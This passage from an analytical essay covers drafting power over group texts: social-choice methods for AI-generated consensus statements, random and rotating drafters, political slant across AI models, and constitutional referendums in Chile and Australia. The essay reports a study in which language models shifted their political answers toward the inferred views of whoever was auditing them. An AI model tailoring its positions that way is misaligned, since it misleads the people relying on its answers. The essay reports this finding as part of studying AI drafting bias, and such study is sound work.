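The margin is necessary because every text on an endless list may be blocked, for instance if everybody always prefers a slightly longer statement. The smallest ε at which nobody can block a text, its "critical ε", also works as a score, and 0 is best. If the sampler produces all positions from 0 to 100 equally often, the scores for the five members' example are 0 for position 50, 0.1 for 70, 0.2 for 80 and 0.4 for 90.

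The algorithm draws texts from the sampler, picks a member at random, has her strike the text she likes least, and repeats this until one text remains. Whenever a member strikes a text, she likes it less than the eventual winner. So if a coalition has made 40% of the strikes, the texts its members all prefer to the winner must lie in the other 60% of the sample, which is too few for the coalition to block it. The rest of the proof shows that a large enough sample represents the members and the sampler's full output.

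For a margin of 0.1 and 95% certainty, Chooi and colleagues' formula gives about 10,800 texts and as many strikes, whatever the size of the group. If members only compared two texts at a time, the simplest version would take about 58 million answers, so in practice a model has to predict nearly all of them. They also prove that any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows with 1/ε², so cleverer methods can't help much in the worst case.

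Writing a good text is much easier than recognising it. Thirty samples contain a text within the 0.1 margin with 95% certainty. The Habermas Machine's sixteen candidates would include such a text at least 81% of the time, judged against the machine's own generator, but the text might not win the machine's vote count.

### The simulated test

Chooi and colleagues had gpt-5-mini, a language model, play 100 invented Americans. For each one, the model wrote a statement on a political topic and ranked all 100 statements as that person would. The researchers then gave each method only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and scored its choice against the full 100. They repeated this 40 times for each of six topics. The table shows the mean critical ε for two topics and for a group made up only of conservatives.

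| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Abortion, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Points by rank (Borda) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | – |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | – |
| Most first choices | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | – |
| Model writes, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.2775 |
| Model writes, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0090 | 0.2313 |
| Model writes, given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.1980 |
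| Model writes, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.1751 |

Veto by consumption was bound to do well, since the score measures what the rule aims for. In the mixed group, the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, scores only slightly worse in absolute terms. A score of 0.01 means that a coalition could block the text only by a very narrow margin. On healthcare, even a random statement scores below 0.01, so the test clearly separates the methods only when opinion is divided.

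The results for conservatives matter more for anyone who asks an AI mediator to write a common-ground statement directly. Given only the topic of abortion, the model did worse than a statement drawn at random. Even with descriptions of the voters, it scored about 80 times higher than veto by consumption (lower is better). Chooi and colleagues had expected the model to do poorly for conservatives because developers train models to suit the general population. A group that differs from that population can get an unintentionally slanted text.

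No people ranked these statements; the model that wrote them did. Simulated rankings can go badly wrong. When the researchers asked the model to score every statement, some settings produced rankings that were almost exactly the reverse of the presentation order. They then had it pick its top ten and bottom ten in rounds, which removed most of the problem. The voting rules ranked in the same order on data from real elections, but the options there were not drafted statements.

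### Fairness one token at a time

Sampling treats the language model as a black box that produces whole texts. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that this gives the model a new form of agenda control, because nobody can see which parts of people's opinions it emphasises. They work instead with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step a base model proposes a few next tokens, so the possible statements form a branching tree. A separate copy of a model, prompted with one member's opinion, represents that member. The method assumes that the more likely this copy is to write a statement, the more the member values it.

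The guarantee applies to a lottery over statements. A coalition that makes up 40% of the group, for example, should not be able to spread 40% of the probability over statements in a way that makes one of its members better off and none worse off. The lottery that maximises the product of the members' expected values always meets this condition. Suppose three of the five members value only statement X and two value only statement Y. The product is largest when X has a 60% chance and Y 40%. If everybody also values a compromise 70% as much as their favourite, the lottery picks the compromise every time.

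The guarantee holds only until a statement is drawn. If X is drawn, two members get a text they do not value at all. To produce a single statement, Blair and Larson instead search for the text that is best for the least satisfied member, keeping the four most promising partial texts at each step. They have no proof that this search is fair. They score a statement by how unlikely it is under the model representing the least satisfied member, so lower is better. On three topics from the Habermas Machine's data, the search averaged 2.87, the best of four ordinary samples 6.35 and the Habermas Machine's own statements 15.69. Much of the gap may arise because the search optimised this score and a different model wrote the Habermas Machine's statements. The model's likelihoods are also weak evidence of people's actual views, since they had only a "somewhat low" correlation with the ratings in a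 dataset of 42 people who had written about abortion and rated statements on it.

The base model still determines which tokens are possible. Even three choices at each of 50 steps give about 7 × 10²³ statements, so Blair and Larson shrink the tree by adding several tokens at a time. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if this removes a statement that everyone values. They recommend using the results as material for discussion, not as binding decisions.

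### Majority disapproval and minority vetoes

A text in the veto core may have no supporters. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) gives an example with three voters and four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. One voter approves *b* and *c*, another *b* and *d*, and the third *c* and *d*. If software breaks ties arbitrarily to turn these ballots into full rankings, each voter may veto a different one of *b*, *c* and *d*, leaving only *a*, which no voter approves.

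Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a group can be said to consent to, when each voter both compares the options and marks those she finds acceptable. Their "disapproval veto core" keeps Moulin's rule but bars a member from helping to block a text that she approves. It protects minorities without requiring broad support. The "approval-weighted veto core" adds that requirement by letting the vetoes grow as approval falls. If *s* members approve a text, a coalition *S* of members who disapprove of it can block it when

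|*S*|/*s* > 1 − (share of texts that everyone in *S* prefers to it).

If more members disapprove than approve, the left side of the inequality exceeds 1 and the text always fails. If 10 of 100 members disapprove and 90 approve, the 10 can veto about 11% of texts, close to the proportional 10%. If 30 disapprove and 70 approve, the 30 can veto about 43%, compared with a proportional 30%.

Suppose that in the five-member group all positions from 0 to 100 count equally and each member approves any text at least as good for them as the reversion point. The table shows which texts have the group's consent.

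| Rule | Reversion at 20 | Reversion at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority approves | 20 to 80 | 0 to 100 |
| Disapproval veto core | 20 to 65 | 0 to 70 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 20 to about 52 | 0 to 70 |

With the reversion at 20, the drafter at 90 can get 80 if majority approval is enough and 65 under the disapproval veto core. Approval weighting lowers the 65 to about 52, almost the median. With the reversion at 0, the drafter can reach 70 under either kind of veto. The member at 35 approves of 70 because the reversion is so bad, so she can't help block it. A convener who uses these rules should therefore ask members which texts they find acceptable in themselves, not which ones beat the reversion.

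Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one, with 319 cases, people ranked four AI-written answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, majority approval accepted an answer that a minority could have blocked under the proportional rule. In 52 cases, the disapproval veto core accepted an answer that fewer than half the people approved. The approval-weighted core did neither in any dataset. The data on these answers and on nine political elections came from people's own judgements. For decisions on kidney allocation and driverless cars, the researchers calculated preferences from weights for different features. The other 600 cases were synthetic. The researchers assumed throughout that voters answer honestly.

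When a statement has several clauses, a group may care less about getting its favourite than about avoiding too many it dislikes. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends the veto core to sets of clauses for this reason. Choosing clauses one at a time with any rule that always picks from the ordinary veto core, and removing each from the list once chosen, produces a set that meets the extended standard. Checking a set that somebody else has chosen is much harder. No known method does it quickly in every case, so a group that receives a finished ten-clause statement may have no quick way to audit it.

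### What control of the sampler is worth

The guarantees define veto power relative to the texts the sampler writes, so whoever chooses the sampler can change who is able to block what. Suppose the sampler writes only texts from 50 to 100, all equally often. The member at 80 prefers practically every other text to the one at 50, so she can block the median text alone. The core moves from 35–65 to 60–70. If the sampler writes only texts from 80 to 100, every member keeps striking the strictest text left, and the winner is close to 80. That is as much as the drafter could get from a single take-it-or-leave-it vote with the reversion at 20.

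The tilt can be much smaller. Chooi and colleagues prove the limit on sampling with a group that splits evenly between two texts. With no margin of error, the core contains only the text that the sampler writes slightly more often.

They accept this dependence because it also protects people. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral texts and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority likes the insult best. The Schulze method picks the insult because it is designed to ignore the number of copies of the neutral text. Under the veto core, the minority can block the insult because it prefers 99% of the texts to it. But if the model wrote 99 insulting texts and one neutral one, a minority of 40% could not block any of the insults.

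Errors in predicting preferences also shift the core. If the system mistakenly predicts 50 for the member at 35, the highest text in the core rises from 65 to 70. Members can cause such errors on purpose, and Ianovski and Kondratev show that a member who judges the core by its worst text can efficiently compute how to misreport her ranking.

Chooi and colleagues say that participants must find the sampler broadly acceptable, and suggest using a base model not yet tuned to be helpful, or one tuned specifically for neutrality. In their experiment, the sampler in effect picked a random participant and wrote from that person's point of view. In the five-member group, if each member's own position counts for a fifth of the texts, the core is 35, 50 and 65. A convener who wanted 90 would have to change the membership or misrepresent the members.

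A group can also test a text after the fact. Computing a critical ε takes only the text, a list of alternatives and the members' rankings, and Chooi and colleagues have published software that does it. An organisation that the convener does not control could use its own model to write the alternatives, and have the members, or a random sample of them, rank these together with the convener's text. In the five-member group, a text at 80 that looked unobjectionable in a slate of 80, 85 and 90 would have a critical ε of about 0.2.

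## Rotating, randomly chosen and multiple drafters

Scoring a text against alternatives can show that a drafter has slanted it, but only once it is written. A group can act earlier by changing who writes. It can rotate the job among members or organisations in an order everyone knows, or pick the drafter by lot. It can also use simultaneous independent drafting, in which several drafters write without seeing one another's texts and the group chooses among the results.

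### One member picked by lot

Suppose the reversion is 20 and one of the five members is chosen at random to write a text under a closed rule. A majority accepts anything from 20 to 80, so each member can pass her own favourite. The group ends up at 20, 35, 50, 65 or 80 with equal probability. The average result is 50, compared with 80 when the drafter at 90 always writes the text, so choosing the drafter at random removes the bias on average.

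But the group adopts only one text. Two of the five possible draws give texts at 20 and 80, which are as far from the median as the text of the drafter at 90. The average distance across all five draws is 18 points. The members at 20, 35 and 50 are better off with a random draw than with that drafter, but no member would prefer it to a guaranteed 50. A better reversion narrows the spread. With the reversion at 40, the five draws give 40, 40, 50, 60 and 60, and the average distance falls to 8.

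### Taking turns

Rotation guarantees each member a turn, while a random draw can pick the same person twice in a row. If every text expires and the reversion returns to 20, five meetings under rotation produce each of the five texts once. But the convener who schedules the topics also knows the drafting order, and can save a subject for the meeting when the member at 80 drafts in order to get a strict rule on it. Fixing the topic before drawing the drafter at random prevents this.

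Rotation works better if each text stays in force until the group replaces it. If members vote for the text nearer their own position, no majority will adopt one further from 50 than the current text. If the members at 80, 20, 65, 35 and 50 draft in that order, the group adopts 80, 20, 65, 35 and finally 50, which no later drafter can replace. But the group's position swings widely until the member at 50 drafts.

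### A new draw for every round

A convener can also hold several rounds on the same text, with a new random drafter each time. Gersbach and Valkanova (2024) analyse this procedure in *Voting with Random Proposers*. Each proposal faces the winner of the previous round, and only the last winner takes effect.

Suppose there are two rounds and the first draw picks the member at 80. If she passes 80, the next drafter can again pass anything from 20 to 80, so the final text is equally likely to be any member's favourite. If she proposes 50, nobody can replace it. Either choice leaves her 30 points from her position on average, but passing 80 risks leaving her 60 points away. In the model, members mind one large loss more than several small ones, so she proposes 50. The other members would also propose 50 if drawn first, so the group gets its median text.

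The threat of the next drafter is weaker in a lopsided group. Suppose the members are at 0, 80, 85, 90 and 95, and the reversion is 0. If the member at 0 is drawn first, proposing the median text would leave her 85 points from her position. If she leaves the reversion in place, the second draw leaves her 70 points away on average, with a one-in-five chance of keeping 0. Gersbach and Valkanova find that two rounds are enough to produce the median text if the mean and median positions are close together, or if either the reversion or the first drafter is not extreme. For the other groups in their model, six rounds produce it with a probability above 96.8%.

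Members don't have to look ahead when they vote, which makes the procedure more practical than many others. But the model assumes a very large group, options on a single line and a distribution of positions that everyone knows. Gersbach and Valkanova expect drafters to moderate their proposals in smaller groups too, or when the distribution is less certain, but have not proved it.

The convener should also draw the second drafter only after the first vote. If the member at 80 knows that the member at 65 will write next, she can propose 80 and let her successor bring the final text to 65. A published rota therefore gives drafters much less reason to moderate their proposals when consecutive turns go to members on the same side.

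### Propose or vote

Under Gersbach's propose-or-vote procedure, each member either proposes a text or keeps their vote. Those who keep their vote choose between two proposals, drawn by lot if there are more than two. If only one member proposes, the group adopts that text without a vote. If nobody does, it adopts the position of a randomly picked member.

In the five-member group, the procedure produces 50 if the member at 50 proposes and the others keep their votes, and no member would gain by changing her choice. If the member at 80 also proposed a text, she would give up her vote, and the voters would be the members at 20, 35 and 65. She would need two of their votes to beat 50, and the member at 35 would support her only if her text were between 20 and 50, which would be worse for her than 50. If the member at 35 proposed 35 against 50, the members at 65 and 80 would outvote the member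 at 20. Any member who gives up her vote shifts the balance among the remaining voters away from her own side. If the member at 50 didn't propose, the randomly picked text would be 18 points from her position on average.

Groups might still settle into a different equilibrium. With an odd number of members, Gersbach rules out every other equilibrium with one or two proposers, but needs further conditions to rule out those with more. With an even number, bad equilibria can exist. In his example, translated to a 0–100 scale, the members are at 10, 20, 80 and 90. The members at 10 and 90 propose their own positions, the two moderates split their votes, and a coin flip decides. Neither moderate gains by proposing a text, because without her vote the extreme text on the far side would win more often. Gersbach suggests adding an artificial voter whenever the number is even, and putting all the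 proposals through a series of votes instead of drawing two.

The analysis assumes that everyone's position is public and that members judge texts only by distance along a line. Gersbach knows of no institution that uses the full procedure. A group using it would hold no ratification vote when only one member proposed a text, so a member at 65 who wrongly thought she was in the middle could set the group's text alone. The procedure also does not restrain an outside drafter, such as an AI mediator, because it has no vote to give up. If the mediator entered a text at 75 against the median member's 50, the remaining four members would split evenly and a coin toss would decide. The convener can let proposers use AI to write, but should not let the AI enter a text of its own.

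### Why independence matters more than number

A second drafter who also prefers 90 changes nothing, because both are content with 80. The table compares this pair with other arrangements, all with the reversion at 20.

| Who drafts | Text the group adopts | Average distance from 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One drafter at 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Two drafters at 90 | 80 | 30 |
| One member, by lot | 20, 35, 50, 65 or 80 | 18 |
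| Two members, by lot, each writing her own favourite | The one nearer to 50 | 10.5 |
| Two members, by lot, who know the median and compete | 50 in eight draws out of ten, otherwise 35 or 65 | 3 |
| One drafter at 10 and one at 90, who know the median and compete | 50 | 0 |

Two members picked by lot do well because usually either they are on opposite sides of the median or one of them is the median member. Gersbach and Valkanova suggest something similar for citizens' assemblies. Two randomly chosen groups of citizens would each write a proposal, and the assembly would vote between them.

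Adding drafters helps much less if they tend to lean the same way. If each of five drafters is equally likely to lean either way, there is about a 6% chance that all five lean the same way. If nine out of ten potential drafters lean upwards, the chance that all five do is 59%, and even with ten drafters it is 35%. Adding one drafter who is known to disagree helps more than adding several from such a pool.

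### How alike AI drafters are

AI makes it easy to add drafters, so a convener could ask models from several developers for a draft each, but tests of political opinion suggest that many of these models lean the same way. Seven of the eight models in *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). The eighth, Grok, leaned slightly right, but not by a statistically significant amount. A convener who picked two of the eight at random would get two left-leaning models three times out of four.

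The models differ more on individual issues. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) compared nine models on 24 issues and found that all nine leaned the same way on eight. DeepSeek's model consistently supported the Chinese government, while the others mostly took the opposite stance. A convener who uses models from several developers can therefore get an opposing drafter on some subjects, but has to know which ones.

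A model's stated views are also a poor guide to how it drafts. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning news articles to summarise. The smaller Qwen2.5 models wrote left-leaning summaries 44% to 54% of the time, while Llama 3 models wrote right-leaning ones 50% to 56% of the time. When Tsirtsis and colleagues had models rewrite people's posts, the slant the models added correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions they expressed directly. On atheism, the added slant and the stated opinions pointed in opposite directions. A convener should therefore test candidate drafters by having them draft statements rather than answer a questionnaire.

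The models slanted texts in largely similar ways, so shared tools could bias the result even when the drafter is chosen at random. Suppose every member who drafts uses the same model, which moves her text up by 10 points unless that would make it fail the vote. The five possible results become 30, 45, 60, 75 and 80, and their average rises from 50 to 58.

Models also resemble one another in wording, though researchers dispute how much that means. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 100 open-ended requests and found that the average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reply that answers to the same question resemble each other anyway. Even answers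 that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The answers in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so sharing a question doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether human writers would be more varied.

Similar wording is a poor guide to a text's position, so it is more useful to check whether the models make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the models may have seen some answers in training. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that every model it tested represented minority opinions less well than others when summarising public input on two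 questions. If that is generally true, a second AI drafter is unlikely to restore what the first left out.

### Changing the prompt or the operator

Drafters that would otherwise agree can produce different statements if they are given different instructions. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put ideological viewpoints in the models' instructions, the slant shifted in predictable directions. For example, the slant in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative. A convener could therefore give two copies of one model opposing instructions. This may not always work, because models sometimes ignore such instructions. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) told one model to agree with a position, another to disagree and a third to be diplomatic, but on sensitive questions their answers sometimes converged on hedged positions.

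The convener can also influence all the drafters at once. The six models in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) leaned left by default, but moved to the right when the question appeared to come from a conservative Republican. Drafters who get the same brief from the same convener may therefore all adopt the slant they infer the convener to have.

A trial on *Habermolt*, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, shows how much a prompt can change a group statement. One model wrote statements from the same opinions using different prompts, and two AI judges rated how ready each statement was to put into practice, on a scale from 1 to 5. With a prompt for a position the majority would endorse, the judges' average ratings were 1.8 and 1.4. With a prompt for the most specific position the majority supported, they were 3.9 and 2.9. A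 convener could test whether its choice of model or prompt matters by generating statements from the same opinions and having its own participants vote between them without knowing which model or prompt produced each one.

### A representative for everyone, but one writer

Whoever writes the joint text still has the drafter's power, even when each participant has a personal AI representative to argue for her. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tests a system in which agents interview the people they represent and then discuss a policy. After each round, a single AI agent called the Policy Writer drafts the text.

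Their first experiment produced policy statements in 1,000 deliberations with simulated participants. The Policy Writer ended every deliberation at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The simulated participants were easily satisfied, so the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, where one participant's gain is another's loss.

In almost 6,000 budget deliberations, participants got a result closer to their own preference when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific percentages. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. Participants with equal numbers of representatives therefore didn't have equal influence on the draft. In the AI constitution experiment, by contrast, the proposals listed first did best.

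The researchers then had 746 people try three processes. Most preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, and they preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI. Representation by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The Policy Writer wrote the text in all three processes, so the study compares ways of taking part but doesn't test what happens when somebody else drafts.

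*Habermolt* lets any agent write a candidate statement, and this seems to help. Two AI judges compared the platform's winning statements from ten deliberations with texts that a single model wrote directly from the opinions. One judge preferred the platform's statement 62% of the time, and the other 93%. When one model wrote 15 candidates for the agents to rank, the judges preferred the winner in only 24% and 36% of comparisons. The platform's users didn't judge the statements. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of having many authors, because the platform's candidates had accumulated over weeks.

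The platform still influences all the agents it hosts, because it writes their prompts and gives them all the same instruction to find common ground. Users can connect agents they run elsewhere with other models, but those agents' opinions were about as similar to one another as those hosted agents wrote from memory. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of the 91 people whose hosted agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one.

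Agents on the same model can also act as a bloc without coordinating. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and agents worked in random pairs for 40 rounds to agree on a description of an abstract shape. The agents' first descriptions were much more alike than the people's. In groups that were one-third agents, the agents contributed 60.7% of the words in the final shared vocabulary. Describing a shape is very different from negotiating a policy, but the result suggests that a platform's default model could have more influence on a joint text than the number of its users would justify.

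### What extra drafters cost

Several drafters can divide one document between them or each write a complete version. Dividing it spreads the power but can make the text incoherent. If each of the five members drafts one clause of a rule, and the group votes on each clause with the reversion at 20, the clauses average 50 but range from 20 to 80. A group might accept that range for five separate subjects, but not for five parts of one rule. Somebody then has to reconcile the clauses, and that editor becomes a drafter. It also matters who drafts which clause, since one may be more important than the other four together.

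Complete versions avoid this problem but take longer to read. Five drafts of 600 words take each member about 15 minutes at 200 words a minute, or 25 hours in total across an assembly of 100. Two short drafts from opposite sides are better than five long ones that agree. A convener can limit the reading time by setting one word limit for all drafts together, as Boehmer and colleagues do for their slates.

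The convener also still decides who is eligible to draft, and a random draw is only as neutral as its list of names. If the convener asks for volunteers and only the members at 65 and 80 come forward, the group ends up at 65 or 80. Drawing publicly from the whole membership and paying drafters for their time should reduce this problem, though some people will still decline. If the convener can repeat the draw until it likes the result, it keeps all its power over who drafts.

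AI systems have no natural membership from which to draw drafters, so the convener has to pick the pool. A better rule is to let the first draft's opponents choose the second drafter. Suppose the member at 90 drafts a text at 80, and the members at 20 and 35, who would vote no, choose the member at 35 to write a rival text. Her text at 35 beats the first by three votes to two and is half as far from the median.

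## Public votes on constitutions and referendum texts

Few countries could let millions of voters draft or amend a constitution, so a convention, a parliament or a president usually writes it. Many countries then hold a ratification vote under a closed rule, in which voters accept or reject the whole text, often hundreds of articles, without amending it. Voters had ratified 69 of the 194 national constitutions in force in 2018 (Elkins and Hudson, 2019, *The constitutional referendum in historical perspective*), and most new constitutions now go to a referendum.

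### The downstream constraint

In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), the political theorist Jon Elster distinguishes upstream and downstream constraints on people who write constitutions. Upstream constraints come from whoever sets up the drafting body and may fix its procedure or rule out some content in advance. Downstream constraints come from the need for ratification. Drafters who know what the ratifying body wants avoid proposing what it would reject, so the constraint can change a text even if nobody votes against it.

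The Americans who wrote the 1787 Constitution needed the states' approval, so they could not ignore the states' interests. The French assembly of 1789 faced a king who claimed a veto over the constitution and was certain to use it unless the constitution gave him a veto over laws.

Drafters can also loosen the constraint of ratification. The American drafters ignored their instructions and sought approval from special conventions in nine states, rather than from all thirteen state legislatures. In 1949 the West German drafters persuaded the occupying powers to let state legislatures ratify the text, arguing that a referendum would leave too much room for Communist propaganda. "A constraint that can be ignored is no constraint", Elster concludes. Drafters who can choose who ratifies the text, and by what majority, can pick a body more likely to approve it.

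A referendum also constrains drafters less when rejecting their text would leave voters with a bad enough alternative. *Introducing Constituent Assemblies* finds no sign that the coming referendum limited Charles de Gaulle when he prepared the French constitution of 1958. He had set out most of its principles in a speech twelve years earlier. France was facing a military rebellion, and a no vote would have kept the institutions that had failed to prevent it. Voters would probably have accepted many different constitutions, so de Gaulle had little reason to change his.

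In *The Citizen as Founder*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Blount (2008) used 413 constitutions to test their hypothesis that drafters who need voters' approval offer voters more power. Of six kinds of public office, from head of state to municipal official, constitutions that went to a referendum made an average of 2.26 elective, compared with 1.8 for the others. Voters elected the head of state under 66% of the constitutions that had gone to a referendum, compared with 14% of those that an executive had issued alone.

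Constitutions that voters had ratified were also far more likely to provide for later referendums, but no more likely to let citizens propose laws themselves. Perhaps drafters concede the rights that constrain them least, since a government can often choose when to hold a referendum and what to ask, whereas a citizens' initiative can put a rival text on the ballot.

Elkins and colleagues warn that a democratic culture might produce both a referendum and more elective offices, so the referendum may not be the cause. Their figures also don't measure how close any of these texts came to what the median voter wanted.

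### How often voters approve

Elkins and Hudson collected data on nearly every national constitutional referendum up to 2016.

| Type of proposal | Votes | Approved | Average yes share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New constitution | 179 | 93.9% | 84% |
| Amendment | 451 | 61.4% | 73% |

Approval rates for constitutional amendments vary by place and period. Gherghina and Qvortrup (2024), in *Compulsory voting, economic conditions and turnout*, found that 71.4% of 154 constitutional referendums passed in democracies between 1980 and 2022, excluding Switzerland, which holds so many that it would have dominated the results. In the American states, voters approved 71.7% of 1,489 amendments from 2003 to 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional amendments since 2003*. Federal amendments pass much less often in Australia, where Kildea (2025) counts 8 successes among 45 proposals, although voters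 approved 9 of the 12 proposals that state governments put to them.

New constitutions pass at a higher rate than amendments partly because authoritarian governments, which seldom lose referendums, replace constitutions more often than other governments do. Leaders also have more freedom to avoid a vote on a new constitution than on an amendment. Elkins and Hudson found 68 new constitutions in countries whose previous constitution required a referendum even for an amendment. Only half of these went to a referendum.

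Voters may also treat whole constitutions and amendments differently. A whole constitution runs to thousands of words on many subjects, so people may have no opinion on most of it and lean towards yes. People who think the existing order has failed may also be more willing to risk a new one. In the Marshall Islands, voters approved a package of four amendments in 1990 but only one of 35 proposals in 1995. The proposals differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

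A general question does not guarantee a yes vote. In 1992 the Canadian government asked voters to accept or reject the Charlottetown Accord, a broad package of constitutional changes, as a whole. Elkins and Hudson cite a suggestion that the government chose vague wording so that minorities who each disliked a different part would not add up to a majority. About 54% voted no.

Gherghina and Qvortrup estimate that voluntary voting nearly doubles the odds of approval and that higher turnout slightly lowers them. They suspect this is because people with little interest in politics tend to prefer the status quo. Elkins and Hudson likewise find that amendments do worse when the vote is held on the same day as an election, which raises turnout. But Australians have to vote in state referendums too, so compulsory voting can't be the whole reason that federal proposals fail. Kildea points to the higher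 profile of federal proposals, the number of interests they affect and the fear that a change will be irreversible.

### Why frequent approval proves little

As in small groups, a high approval rate could mean that drafters write what voters want, or only that they know how far they can go. The size of the majority is more informative, since a drafter who goes to the limit should win narrowly, as in New York's larger school districts. But the average yes share of 84% is only partly reassuring, because such a drafter wins narrowly only if some voters would accept a no. Suppose the five members are founding a state, and each thinks that having no constitution is as bad as having one 70 points from her own position. The drafter's favourite text, at 90, then passes unanimously, with an advantage of 40 points. Several of the largest majorities in the data also come from countries whose official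 counts are open to doubt.

Governments also rarely hold votes they expect to lose, so the approval rate partly measures how well they forecast. Elkins and Hudson examined the 11 new constitutions that voters rejected. In five cases, the drafters had to hold a referendum. In four others (Uruguay in 1980, the Seychelles in 1992, Albania in 1994 and Zimbabwe in 2000), an ambitious leader or regime misjudged the voters. The remaining two were early votes under unusual rules.

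Voters may ratify a text they think is second-rate even if they expect that rejecting it would lead to another draft. Elkins and colleagues point out that this can happen when reaching agreement was visibly hard, because voters don't want the drafters to have to start again.

### Six votes and their rules

The next table lists six referendums in which the public judged a text or design that a smaller body had prepared.

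| Vote | Who prepared the text | Reversion | Needed to pass | Yes share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, republic, 1999 | Government, using a convention's model | The monarchy | A national majority, and a majority in four of six states | 45.1% |
| British Columbia, voting system, 2005 | 160 citizens drawn by lot | The existing voting system | 60% of votes, and a majority in 60% of districts | 57.7% |
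| Iceland, constitution, 2012 | Council of 25 citizens | The constitution of 1944 | No binding rule | About 67% |
| New Zealand, flag, 2016 | Panel of 12, plus one design that parliament added | The existing flag | A majority | 43.3% |
| Chile, constitution, 2022 | Elected convention of 155 | The existing constitution | A majority | 38.1% |
| Chile, constitution, 2023 | Elected council of 51, working from an expert draft | The existing constitution | A majority | 44.2% |

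Only the Icelandic text won its vote, and it never took effect.

### Chile's two rejected drafts

In October 2020 almost 80% of Chilean voters chose to have a new constitution written, according to OnCubaNews' *Chile rechaza propuesta de nueva Constitución con el 61,86% de los votos* (2022). An elected convention spent a year writing a text of 388 articles to replace the constitution adopted under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. In September 2022, 7,882,958 people voted against the text and 4,860,093 for it (electoral service figures in Bravo, *Plebiscito 2022*, 2022). About a million fewer people voted for the text than had voted to have a new constitution, although turnout had risen by more than five million.

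Chile's convention knew from the start that the public would vote on its text, which should have restrained it. One reason it didn't is that the members whose agreement the drafters needed were unlike the voters. Each article required two thirds of the convention, but parties of the right held less than a third of the seats, so the others could write the text without them. Fewer than half of eligible voters had taken part in electing the convention, but voting on its text was compulsory, and about 86% turned out. *Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) argues that new constitutions improve liberal democracy most when representatives of many political forces have to cooperate, more than when citizens take part directly. Chile's two-thirds rule did not make it necessary for the rest of the convention to cooperate with the right.

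The consequences of rejection had also become less bad. Shortly before the vote, Congress made the existing constitution easier to amend, and politicians on both sides were promising another attempt if the text failed. Chileans who wanted a new constitution but disliked this one could therefore vote no without giving up on getting one. Diario La Voz's *En 16 regiones de Chile se impuso la opción del rechazo* (2022) reported the day after the vote that left and right agreed the process should continue.

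Chilean voters rejected a 388-article draft constitution in 2022, but the result does not show which articles they objected to. The draft defined Chile as a plurinational state, replaced the Senate with a chamber of regions and included a right to abortion, and different voters may have objected to different parts. Some may have disliked the convention that wrote it or the government. Fernández and Guzmán (2022), in *Resultados Plebiscito 2022*, looked for explanations by comparing results across Chile's communes, the smallest units of local government. Such comparisons can show what kinds of places rejected the text, but not which clause led a given voter to reject it.

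For Chile's second attempt at a new constitution, the parties in Congress set tighter limits in advance. They agreed on twelve principles and appointed experts to write a first draft, which an elected council then revised. But the Republicans, a hard-right party that had opposed replacing the constitution, won the most seats on the council. With the rest of the right, they had more than the three fifths needed to change the experts' text. In December 2023, 55.8% of voters rejected the council's version, including many on the left who had spent years trying to replace the existing constitution.

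This pattern can occur in the five-member group. Suppose the reversion is 60 and the first drafters write 25. The members at 50, 65 and 80 reject it. If the next drafters write 85, only the member at 80 accepts it. A text at 50 would have passed by three votes to two, but neither side wrote one. A large no vote on the first text shows only that most voters preferred 60 to that text, though it is easy to mistake for support for the other side's programme.

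### Opponents who wanted different things

In November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her representative, the Governor-General, with a president appointed by two thirds of parliament. A constitutional convention had chosen this model the year before, with 73 delegates for it, 57 against and 22 abstaining. Monarchists opposed it, as did republicans who wanted the public to elect the president. The no side won 54.9% of the vote and a majority in every state.

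Invented figures for 100 voters show how a republic can lose even when most voters want one.

| Group | Voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchists | 35 | Monarchy | Appointed president | Elected president |
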